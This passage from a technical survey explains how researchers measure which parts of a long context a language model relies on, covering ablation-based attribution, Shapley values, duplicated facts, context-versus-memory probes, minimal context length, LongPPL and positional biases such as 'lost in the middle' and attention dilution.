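where aₕ(s) is the attention that head *h* gives to the passage while the model writes the answer, and θₕ is a fixed weight for that head. To learn these weights, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random parts of 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and fitted the weights to the effects. This takes about 64,000 runs, but only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single forward pass. Compared with 32 removals for every answer, AT2 pays for itself after about 2,000 answers.

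On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model for each answer to the results of many removals, even where average attention did badly. Head weights learned from general instructions worked about as well as weights learned for the task at hand. Attention therefore contains much of the information about which parts of the context an answer relied on, but finding the heads that contain it requires ablation. AT2's scores are still predictions of what removal would do, so a surprising score is worth checking by actually removing the text.

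Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, asked how many evaluations leave-one-out really requires. Their algorithm turns tokens down gradually instead of deleting them. It uses derivatives of the output to estimate what full removal would do. The proof assumes *stability*, which means that the higher-order terms of the output's Taylor expansion, including those for interactions among many tokens, shrink quickly. The algorithm then estimates all scores to within an error proportional to ε, with high probability, in a number of evaluations proportional to

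√log(1/ε) / ε.

The length of the context doesn't appear in this expression. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations, whether the context has a thousand tokens or a million. Each evaluation takes more compute than an ordinary run because of the derivatives. The experiments used only Llama-3.2-1B.

### Removing text that seems unused

Attribution scores can also improve answers. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, scored the context sentences with ContextCite, pruned the context to the top-scoring material, and asked again. With the pruned context, the model's answers were better on average, and it was better at judging whether its own answers were correct. On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, pruning with AT2 scores improved answers more than pruning with scores computed from 32 removals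 per answer.

Keeping only the top-scoring sentences can correct a wrong answer, even though those sentences led to it. The researchers say this can happen when the model drew on the right sentences but misinterpreted them because of distracting text, but not when it drew on the wrong sentences. The improvement suggests that such misinterpretations are fairly common.

It also shows that a passage with a low score can still be harmful. The scores describe how each passage supports the answer the model gave, and many passages that each have little effect can together prevent a better answer. Under the definition of reliance, if removing irrelevant pages changes an answer, the answer did rely on them, though it should not have.

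### When two documents contain the same answer

Suppose two documents each state the answer to a question. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 if it has either document or both, and 0.10 if it has neither. Removing either document alone leaves the probability at 0.95, so leave-one-out gives each a score of zero, even though the answer depends on having at least one.

The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this. It adds the documents one at a time, records how much each raises the probability when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. If document A comes first, it raises the probability by 0.85, and if it comes second, by nothing. The average is 0.425, and document B gets the same. In general, with *n* documents,

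φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't include document *i*, and v(S) is the probability of the answer when the model has only the documents in S.

The Shapley value also has a limitation. Suppose the answer requires both documents, so that its probability is 0.95 with both and 0.10 otherwise.

| | Either document is enough | Both documents are needed |
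|---|---|---|
| Probability with both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability with A only | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Probability with B only | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Probability with neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 0.85 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.425 | 0.425 |

The Shapley values are identical, although in one case the model is combining evidence and in the other it has a spare copy of the evidence. Anyone studying integration should therefore report the probability for each combination, or at least both scores.

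ContextCite has trouble with copies too. Fitting its linear model to the four combinations in the middle column, without the LASSO penalty, gives both documents equal positive weights. But the fitted probabilities are 0.29 with neither document, 0.84 with one and 0.99 with both, while the true values are 0.10, 0.95 and 0.95. Testing on held-out versions can expose this kind of misfit. With five copies, a random version lacks all of them only one time in 32, so a set of 32 versions has about a 36% chance of including none without the fact.

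Exact Shapley values require too much computation for most contexts. A HotpotQA context has 42 sentences on average, which gives about 4.4 trillion subsets, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes the calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. Averaging over a sample of random orders gives an estimate, but 50 orders of 42 sentences still take about 2,100 evaluations. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation by training a small network to estimate how useful a set of sentences is. Their scores can help select text for a model to read, but they don't show what the model relied on, because they are calculated without the model that answers.

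Real documents often state the same fact in more than one place. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, checked questions about long PDFs and found that for 19.5% of them, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the location that annotators had marked. In financial reports, the figure was 54%, though from only 26 questions. They then covered up the facts in questions of this kind that models had answered correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had answered 32 of these questions correctly, still answered 30 when the marked location was covered, but 17 when all known copies were. For the 13 questions that it missed only when the other copies were covered too, the usual test of covering just the marked location would have suggested that the answer didn't depend on the fact, when it did. Across four models, this happened for 41% to 56% of the questions.

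The remedy is to treat all copies of a fact as one source and remove them together. In a test on three models, covering the copies that software found had 78% of the additional effect of covering every copy that annotators found. Yuan and colleagues stress that even then, the test shows that the answer depended on the fact but not which copy the model read.

### Other problems with deletion

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the ones around it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. In the lease, deleting clause 14 would leave an amendment to a missing clause. Removing whole sections or editing a detail, such as changing "thirty" to "sixty", can reduce this problem.

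Deletion can also produce text unlike what the model normally receives. If half the sentences in a lease are missing, the model may treat the remaining clauses differently than it would in the complete lease. Leave-one-out keeps the text closer to normal. One can also replace the sentence with a neutral placeholder or, as AT2 does in training, block attention to its tokens and leave everything else in place. Removing an irrelevant passage of the same length is a useful control, because any effect that both removals share is probably due to the disruption.

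A third problem is that the model can draw on what it has already written. Suppose it writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If one tests the second sentence while keeping the first, deleting the birth date from the context may have no effect, because the model can calculate the age from its own previous sentence. The same thing can happen on a larger scale when the model copies a clause from the document into its reasoning and then answers from the copy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore treat the sentences of the reasoning as sources, alongside those of the document. One can then trace the answer to a sentence in the reasoning, and that sentence to a passage in the document. A simpler test, though it takes more compute, is to delete the passage and let the model write everything again, including the reasoning.

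### Context or memory?

Knowledge from training can hide a model's reliance on a passage, just as a second copy of the passage can, but it can't be deleted from the context. If the model would have answered "thirty days" anyway, removing the amendment doesn't change the answer, even if the model used it.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller trained three open models on cybersecurity texts and compared attribution scores for the same passages before and after training. ContextCite, AttriBoT and another ablation method mostly gave lower scores once the model had learned the material. The passages' rankings also changed. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale that gives most weight to the top few places and where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers also adapted four attribution methods to distinguish passages the model had trained on from those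 it had not. The best method was correct 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is somewhat harsh, because a model can answer from a passage in its context even if it has seen the passage before.

One can start by asking the question without the document. If the model already answers "thirty days", deleting the amendment will reveal little, and it is better to change the number in it to an unlikely one, such as forty-one. An answer of forty-one must then have come from the document. But this edit may create a conflict between the document and the model's knowledge. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) object in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* that experiments of this kind confuse where an answer comes from with how the model settles contradictions.

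They trained a probe without such conflicts. They picked names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether each model could supply them without the passage. They removed the names a model could supply from the text, so that it had to recall them, and left in the others, so that it had to read them. The probe learned to distinguish the two cases from the model's activations as the model began to answer. On new passages, a linear probe reached a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect, and a slightly more complex probe that read the activations at the end of the name reached 0.96. Without further training, the linear probe also classified 92% to nearly 100% of cases correctly on two other sets of questions.

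Some of this success may come from the wording of the passages, because classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67. But the probe detected more than the presence of a document. When the researchers paired irrelevant passages with questions that a model could answer from memory, the probe still assigned 92% of the answers to memory. It did less well, scoring 0.72, when the irrelevant passage happened to contain the answer.

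When a model knew the answer and also had a passage that contained it, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. This is compatible with the low ablation scores that Trinh and colleagues found, because ablation measures whether the model needed the passage to answer, while the probe estimates which source it used. The models may well have taken the answer from the passage even though they could have answered without it. However, there is no independent record of which source the models used in these cases, and the probe was trained only on cases with one possible source.

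The probe works best when the answer is a name, must be trained separately for each model, and has so far been tried on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It also distinguishes only between context and memory, so if it attributes "thirty days" to the context, one still has to edit or remove passages to find out whether the answer came from page 97.

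## How much context does a typical next word need?

Researchers have also used ablation on ordinary text, removing distant context and testing how well a model still predicts each next word. The usual measure is the model's *loss* on a token, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

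### Early measurements

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, studied a recurrent model, the usual kind before transformers. They gave it only the most recent tokens and increased the number until perplexity was within about 1% of its value with all the earlier text. This took about 150 tokens for newspaper articles and 250 for Wikipedia. To predict determiners such as "the", the model used only the last 10 tokens, while rare words required more than 200. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect, but replacing it with unrelated text made predictions worse, so the model was apparently using the words in the distant text but not their order.

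Transformers can use text from further back, but it may not help them predict most words. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested two transformers on inputs of up to 8,000 tokens. Text more than 2,000 tokens back improved predictions for only a small set of tokens, such as those the model could copy from that text, and it helped most in novels.

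O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, tried to find out what makes distant text useful. They trained models from scratch on Wikipedia. One model had no extra text, one had an extra 512 tokens of earlier text, and the others had those 512 tokens in a damaged form. The share of usable information that the damage removed is

(loss with damaged text − loss with intact text) / (loss without the text − loss with intact text).

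They calculated this separately for the first 256 tokens after the damaged text and for the 256 tokens after those.

| Change to the extra text | Loss of information, first 256 tokens | Loss of information, next 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
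| Substitute the preceding 512 tokens | 55% | 69% |

Keeping only the nouns removed 20% of the information for the first 256 tokens. In the lease, this would leave only "period clause days" from the amendment, without the number the user asked about. Average loss can therefore stay almost the same even when a fact is removed. The percentages are also shares of a small benefit, since increasing the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%. O'Connor and Andreas warn that the same analysis might lead to very different conclusions for question answering.

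They trained a new model for each kind of damage, so their results describe what a model can learn to use. A model trained on intact text may rely on more than that. When they damaged the text only at test time, deleting classes of words hurt predictions much more than it did after retraining, though part of the difference may come from the unfamiliar input.

### Minimal context length

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much text a model needs to predict each individual token. They define the *minimal context length* as the smallest number ℓ for which two things are true when the model has only the last ℓ tokens:

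- its most likely next token is the one that actually comes next, and
- that token's probability is at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's.

They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B on six collections of text. Three contained short texts (Reddit stories, news and Wikipedia articles), cut to 1,000 tokens. The other three contained US government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, with 6,000 to 7,000 tokens of context. They sampled 100 places in each of 100 documents per collection and kept those where the model, with all the preceding text, predicted the next token correctly and confidently. For the long documents, they then blocked attention to everything except the last 32 tokens, then the last 96, and so on in steps of 64, until the model again predicted the token correctly and confidently.

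In the long documents, 75% to 80% of these predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens, or about 70 English words. Since 96 was the second length they tried, many of those predictions may have needed much less. Predictions that needed more context were rarer, roughly following a power law with an exponent between −1.5 and −2, so those needing twice the length were about a third to a quarter as common. The pattern held in eight languages and in mathematical, medical and programming texts, and it was slightly stronger in reasoning text written by a language model.

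This measure checks only the most likely token, but distant text can change the other probabilities as well. The researchers therefore defined a second measure, the *distributionally aware* minimal context length. It is the smallest ℓ for which the model's whole distribution over next tokens is close to the one it produces with the full context. The distance between two distributions p and q is

JSD(p, q) = √[½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)], where m = (p + q)/2

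and each sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the last 96 tokens give "days" a probability of 0.60 and "weeks" 0.40, while the full context gives them 0.88 and 0.12. The most likely word is the same, with a large enough lead, so 96 tokens are enough on the first measure. But with natural logarithms the distance is about 0.23. This exceeds 0.2, the looser of the two limits the researchers used, so on the second measure the model needs more text.

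For Llama-3-8B, the share of predictions for which a short context was enough fell by roughly half.

| Text | Context available | Correct and confident top token | Similar distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | Last 96 tokens | 75% | 36% |
| News | Last 64 tokens | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia | Last 64 tokens | 78% | 32% |

In the government reports, text more than 96 tokens back changed the probabilities by more than the limit in nearly two-thirds of cases. Someone who looked only at the most likely word would miss much of that influence.

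### Boosting words that depend on distant text

Vakilian and colleagues suspected that language models become biased towards predicting from nearby words because nearby words are usually enough to predict the next word in training text. They built a decoding method, TaBoo, to counteract this bias each time the model generates a token.

1. Compute the next-token distribution twice, once from the full context and once from the last 32 tokens.
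2. If the distance between the two is 0.1225 or less, leave the full-context distribution alone.
3. Otherwise, find the tokens whose probability is more than 0.05 higher with the full context.
4. Multiply the probabilities of those tokens by a fixed factor, rescale everything to add up to 1, and sample.

Suppose a model is about to state the notice period in a lease. With the full context, it gives "thirty" a probability of 0.40 and "ninety" 0.45, but with only the last 32 tokens it gives them 0.05 and 0.45, so only "thirty" gains from the distant text. If the factor is 2, then after renormalizing, "thirty" rises to 0.57 and "ninety" falls to 0.32, which makes the correct answer, "thirty", the most likely one.

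TaBoo raised average scores in all eleven combinations of model and question set in the main test. On questions about stories, it raised F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 24.0 to 32.0 for Llama-3-8B and from 33.6 to 38.5 for Qwen2-7B. An older method that adjusts every token did better for Llama-3-8B on these questions, scoring 35.4.

These gains are consistent with a bias towards nearby text, but part of the improvement may come from making the sampling less random. The researchers sampled five answers to each question, and the best of the five improved less than the average. For Qwen2-7B on HotpotQA, the average rose from 59.4 to 63.2 while the best fell from 80.5 to 79.2.

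### From the next word to a whole answer

For several reasons, the 75–80% figure does not imply that a model ignores most of the document when it answers a question.

The researchers kept only predictions that the model got right with confidence. This makes sense for measuring how much text a prediction requires, since a wrong prediction has no minimal context length. But it favours easy tokens, such as the end of a common phrase. Some discarded tokens may have required facts from several distant places that the model failed to combine.

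An average over words also understates how often answers depend on distant text, because one wrong word can make a whole answer wrong. In "The tenant must give thirty days' notice", nearly every word follows from the question or from ordinary grammar, and only "thirty" requires the amendment on page 97. If each token in a 20-token answer had an independent 20% chance of needing distant text, about 99% of such answers would contain at least one token that needed it. Real tokens are not independent, but answers that need distant text can still be common even if tokens that need it are uncommon.

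Vakilian and colleagues' work on questions supports the same conclusion. They used questions about stories with one- or two-word answers, excluding those the model could answer without the story. More than half of the answer tokens gained at least 0.05 in probability when the model had the full context instead of the last 32 tokens, compared with fewer than 5% of other tokens.

A short context can be *sufficient* for a prediction even if the model relies on more text when it has it. For example, if a document states a fact twice, the model may use both statements even though one would be enough. The main results come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and none of the experiments used text longer than about 7,000 tokens, so they don't show how often a much larger model would benefit from something 200,000 tokens back.

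### Why average loss says little about long contexts

If most tokens need only nearby text, a model can have a low average loss and still make poor use of a long document. For example, *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that LLaMA2, with a window of only 4,096 tokens, had about the same perplexity as models with long windows.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, proposed measuring loss only on tokens that depend on distant text. To find them, they compare a strong model's predictions with the full context and with only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts if

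log p(token | full context) − log p(token | short context) > 2, and

log p(token | full context) > −2.

The first condition requires the distant text to make the token at least 7.4 times as likely. The second requires the token to have a probability of at least 0.135 with the full context, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict even then. Another model's *LongPPL* is its perplexity on the selected tokens. To check the two conditions, the researchers applied them to a retrieval test with known answers, where the conditions separated answer tokens from the rest with 98.2% accuracy.

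In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 1.42% of 327 million tokens from government reports met these criteria. Suppose one model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.5, another gives each 0.05, and the two models perform identically on the rest. Their LongPPL scores would be 2 and 20, but their average loss would differ by only 0.0142 × log 10, or 0.033, and their ordinary perplexity by about 3%.

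Fang and colleagues calculated both measures for a range of models, using government reports, and compared them with the models' scores on three long-context tests. A good measure should have a correlation near −1 with those scores, because models with lower perplexity should score higher.

| Test | Ordinary perplexity | LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
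| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

LongPPL is therefore much better at predicting which models do well on these tests. But it still measures only whether a model predicts the right token, which the model could do by copying one distant name without combining any evidence. LongPPL also relies on a model to select the tokens, so it will miss uses of distant text that the selecting model cannot make.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) agrees that averaging over all tokens is misleading, but argues that perplexity also favours less confident models. Suppose a model chooses between two answers ten times. It gives the right one a probability of 0.99 nine times and 0.001 once, so its perplexity is 2.01. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 eight times and 0.4 twice. Its perplexity is lower, at 1.81, although it is right only eight times instead of nine. Choosing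 better tokens to average over doesn't remove this problem.

### Consequences for training

Developers normally train models to reduce average loss, so the rarity of context-dependent tokens also affects what models learn. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) suggests that weighting every token equally may be one reason models struggle with long contexts. Fang and colleagues tested a training loss that gives more weight to tokens helped by distant text. After 200 training steps on books, Llama-2-7B scored 46% on LongEval with the new loss and 24% with the standard one. Its LongBench score improved much less, from 26.9 to 28.2, so the method may mainly have improved retrieval.

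Models with almost the same average loss can also differ in how they learn to use distant text. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a small full-attention model with six hybrids, in which half the layers used sliding windows or recurrence. Ordinary loss was almost the same for all seven designs at every stage of training. LongPPL differed widely early in training and was worst for the hybrid with the largest sliding window, 2,048 tokens. The researchers argue that a large window already supplies most of what is needed to predict the next token, so the full-attention layers get little training in finding anything further back. The gap in LongPPL nearly closed with enough training.

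## Do position and length change how much a passage counts?

Position and length can both change how much a passage counts, but the effect varies greatly between models and depends on what the surrounding text contains. Newer models mostly do better than those in the best-known experiments, which date from 2023.

### "Lost in the Middle"

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each came with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the closest matches a search system found that didn't contain it. The researchers varied the position of the passage with the answer and checked whether the model's output contained a correct answer. Here are the percentages of questions answered correctly with 20 passages, or roughly 3,000 tokens.

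| Model | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores formed a U-shaped curve. They were highest when the useful passage was near the start or end of the context and lowest when it was in the middle, where the model did slightly worse than with no passages at all. It scored 88.3% when given only the useful passage, so the irrelevant passages lowered its accuracy even when the useful one was in the best position. GPT-4 scored higher on a sample of 500 questions, but its curve was also U-shaped. The other models' curves were less pronounced. LongChat did better mainly when the useful passage was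 near the start, and scores for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B varied by less than five points across positions.

Some preference for the first passage may have been reasonable, since search engines put the best result first. When the researchers shuffled the other passages and told the models that the order was random, accuracy fell slightly when the answer was in the first passage and rose slightly when it was in the middle or at the end, but the U-shape remained.

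In a simpler task, models received 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and only had to copy the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window fell to 45.6% accuracy when the pair it needed was at the worst position in a list of 300. When the identifier appeared before the list as well as after it, the same model got every answer right. This is expected, because the causal mask lets a model use the identifier while processing the list only if the identifier comes first. The same change made little difference on the questions about Wikipedia passages.

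### Newer models on the same kind of test

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from Chinese developers on school mathematics problems, each placed in the middle or at the end of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of other text. The other text consisted of similar problems with worked solutions, similar problems without answers, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. The table gives the percentage of problems that eight of the models solved, with each developer's older model above its newer one.

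| Model | Worked solutions, 64,000 tokens: end | Middle | Unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 8 | 98 | 22 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 100 | 44 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 | 56 | 90 | 64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 | 98 | 94 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98 | 92 | 94 | 40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 78 |

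When the problem was placed among worked solutions, three of the four newer models did about as well with it in the middle as at the end. The fourth, MiMo, improved a lot but still did worse in the middle. When the problem was placed among unanswered problems, all eight models still did much worse in the middle, even in a fairly short context. Each percentage comes from only 50 problems, so a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, but most of the drops in the last column are larger than that.

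These results don't fully isolate the effect of position. In Liu and colleagues' test, the question stayed at the end and only the evidence moved, but here the whole problem moved. A model that receives a hundred unanswered problems may solve the wrong one, and Zhang and colleagues accept that this could explain part of their results. Accuracy fell far less when the surrounding text was unrelated prose. Three of the five older models then stayed within four points of their accuracy with the problem at the end, at every length, although Qwen 2.5-7B, the weakest, lost 30 points at 64,000 tokens. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token context brought all nine models within four points of the accuracy they normally reached with the problem there.

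Other recent tests also find that the effect of position depends on the task. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on finding one sentence in a long text, and saw no notable difference between the 11 positions they tried. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that Claude did no worse on facts in the middle, even with 97.5% of its context window full, when each question named a drug, a target and an assay that together identified exactly one fact. By contrast, *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that the base version of Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B was weakest at retrieving sentences 30% to 80% of the way through texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. Further training on long texts reduced the problem substantially. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle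 Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (November 2026) proposes a remedy that changes how a trained model encodes positions, without further training.

The shape of the curve may also depend on how full the window is. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues found in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) that the U-shape fades once the input takes up more than half of the window. Early passages then lose their advantage, and accuracy mostly depends on how close a passage is to the end. If this holds for newer models, a good result at 64,000 tokens, about 6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's million-token window, is little evidence of how the model performs when the window is fuller. The 2023 data don't fit the pattern very well, though. Twenty passages filled about 72% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's ordinary window and 18% of the 16,000-token version's, yet the two versions' scores differed by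 at most 0.3 points at any position.

### How the causal mask favours early tokens

Early tokens have an advantage because later tokens can attend to them both directly and indirectly, through the tokens in between. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each one gives equal weight to itself and every earlier token. The table shows how much of the last token's vector comes from each token.

| Network | First token | Second | Third |
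|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Two layers | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Three layers | 0.787 | 0.176 | 0.037 |
| Two layers, half of each vector carried over | 0.319 | 0.236 | 0.444 |

In the second layer, a third of the last token's content comes from each position, but half of the second position's vector already comes from the first token. The first token's share therefore grows with each layer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a network with only causal attention, this share approaches 1 as the number of layers increases, regardless of the text.

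Real transformers don't behave like this, partly because they have *residual connections*, which add each layer's output to the vector it received instead of replacing that vector. A token near the end therefore keeps much of its own content. The last row of the table shows a simple version where each new vector is half old vector and half attention output. Even with three tokens and two layers, the shares form a U.

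Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked this out for long texts. Without residual connections, a token at a fraction *x* of the way through the text has an influence on the last position proportional to

(ln(1/x))ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

where H is the number of layers. With three layers, this is 2.65 at a tenth of the way through, 0.24 at the halfway point and 0.006 at nine tenths. Residual connections add a spike at the final token. Chowdhury then took a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights and measured how much small changes to each input token affected the final vector. Influence followed the predicted U before the network had learned anything, and removing the position encoding made almost no difference. A trained copy kept the overall shape, with extra peaks where one document ended and another began.

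The strength of residual connections varies from layer to layer. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured this strength in ten trained models and used it to predict how influence is distributed over a text. For the prediction to match the measured distribution, influence would have to move by an average of 9% of the text's length, compared with 62% for a theory without residual connections.

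Both studies measure influence and do not claim to explain accuracy. A token can have little influence on average and still determine the answer when a question depends on it. Herasimchyk and colleagues' main comparison also uses texts of only 256 tokens. Some models do equally well with passages in the middle, which suggests that training can overcome the architecture's bias, at least for some tasks.

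Some models have an encoder with no causal mask, so every part of the input can attend to every other part. Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy of one of these, Flan-UL2, differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions for the relevant passage when inputs were no longer than those in its training. With longer inputs, it was less accurate when the passage was in the middle.

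### How position encodings favour nearby tokens

Most models also have a position encoding that favours nearby tokens within each layer. ALiBi, the encoding in MPT-30B and some other older models, subtracts *m* times the distance from each attention score. If *m* is 0.01, the score of a token 1,000 positions back drops by 10, which divides its weight relative to the current token by about 22,000. RoPE, now much more common, rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so their dot product depends on the distance between the tokens. Wu and colleagues show that this can also favour nearby tokens, but much more weakly.

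The causal mask and the encoding pull in opposite directions. In Wu and colleagues' analysis of a network with ALiBi and no residual connections, influence is greatest at a distance of about

t / (eᵐ − 1)

tokens, where *t* is the number of layers. With 24 layers and an *m* of 0.01, this is about 2,400 tokens back. Doubling the number of layers doubles the distance, and doubling *m* roughly halves it.

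### What training rewards

Training can strengthen or weaken these tendencies. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find the label of an item in a list of eight. When the right item was equally likely to be in any position, no U-shape appeared, although deeper networks increasingly favoured early items. When the right item was always first or last, two-layer networks with position encodings did well on items at both ends and worse on those in the middle.

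A less obvious mixture of training tasks can have the same effect. In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* (2025), Salvatore, Wang and Zhang trained models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and another was to recall only the last items, up to seven. Models that learned only the first task recalled nearly everything but tended to start from the beginning of the list. When two GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their recall of the full list became U-shaped, even though that task gave every position equal importance. A larger model, Llama-3.2 1B, still recalled items almost perfectly from every part of the list.

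Salvatore and colleagues also trained T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, to recall whole lists, and found no advantage for early items. In the models that did show this advantage, disrupting the layers with strong attention sinks removed it but had little effect on recall of the last few items. This suggests that the sinks help these models recall from the whole list.

Ordinary training text rewards attention to nearby words, because predicting most next words requires little else. Why models also attend to the beginning is less clear. Liu and colleagues found that MPT-30B had a U-shaped curve even before it was trained to follow instructions, so the pattern does not come only from that training, in which the instruction often comes first. The gap between the model's best and worst positions was nearly 10 points before this training and about 4 points after it.

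### Attention dilution

Length can matter even if position doesn't. Attention weights add up to 1, so each extra token takes some weight from the others. If one token's score exceeds the scores of all *n* − 1 others by δ, and those others are equal, the token's weight is

w = exp(δ) / (exp(δ) + n − 1).

| Score gap δ | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52% | 1% | 0.1% |
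| 10 | 96% | 18% | 2% |
| 15 | 99.97% | 97% | 77% |

A gap of 10 is therefore large enough for a short text but too small for a very long one. A model can compensate with a gap that is not much larger, because making the text ten times as long has the same effect as reducing the gap by 2.3. A gap of 14.6 gives the token the same 96% of the weight among 100,000 tokens that a gap of 10 gives it among 1,000. But the heads have to produce gaps that large, and Gemma 2B's average gap of 5.69 would give one token only about 0.3% of the weight among 100,000 tokens.

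Using several layers can also reduce dilution. Suppose a head gives the amendment in the lease 18% of its weight. The vector at the current position then contains some information about the amendment, and the next layer can use it to form a more specific query. If that raises the gap from 10 to 13, the weight rises to 82%. Sliding windows and sparse attention also reduce dilution, because fewer tokens share the weight. Among the 2,048 tokens that DeepSeek-V3.2 selects, a gap of 10 gives the right token about 91% of the weight, provided that the indexer selected it.

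A relevant passage usually has more than one relevant token. Ten tokens whose attention scores are each 10 higher than those of the other tokens would together get 69% of the attention weight in a context of 100,000 tokens.

Even a small attention weight may be enough for a token to count if the contributions of the other tokens mostly cancel out. Suppose all value vectors have length 1 and point in random directions, and one token among 100,000 has an attention score 10 higher than the others before the softmax. That token contributes a vector of length 0.18, while the other 99,999 contribute a sum of length about 0.003. But real value vectors aren't random, and those from passages on the same topic may well add up instead of cancelling. If they do, dilution should do the most harm when a long text contains many passages that resemble the relevant one.

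### Length when the evidence is easy to find

Du and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of failing to find the evidence. They put the evidence at the start, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens between them. The tasks were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming, and adding three variables from a list of 50. They tested five models and report that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% even when models could retrieve everything they needed. They checked retrieval only for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, not for the three closed models.

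Replacing the essays between the evidence and the question with blank space helped, but with 30,000 blank tokens, Llama and Mistral still lost at least 7 points on every task, and Llama lost 48 points on adding variables. The researchers then masked the text in between, so the models could attend only to the evidence and the question. These are the percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
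|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
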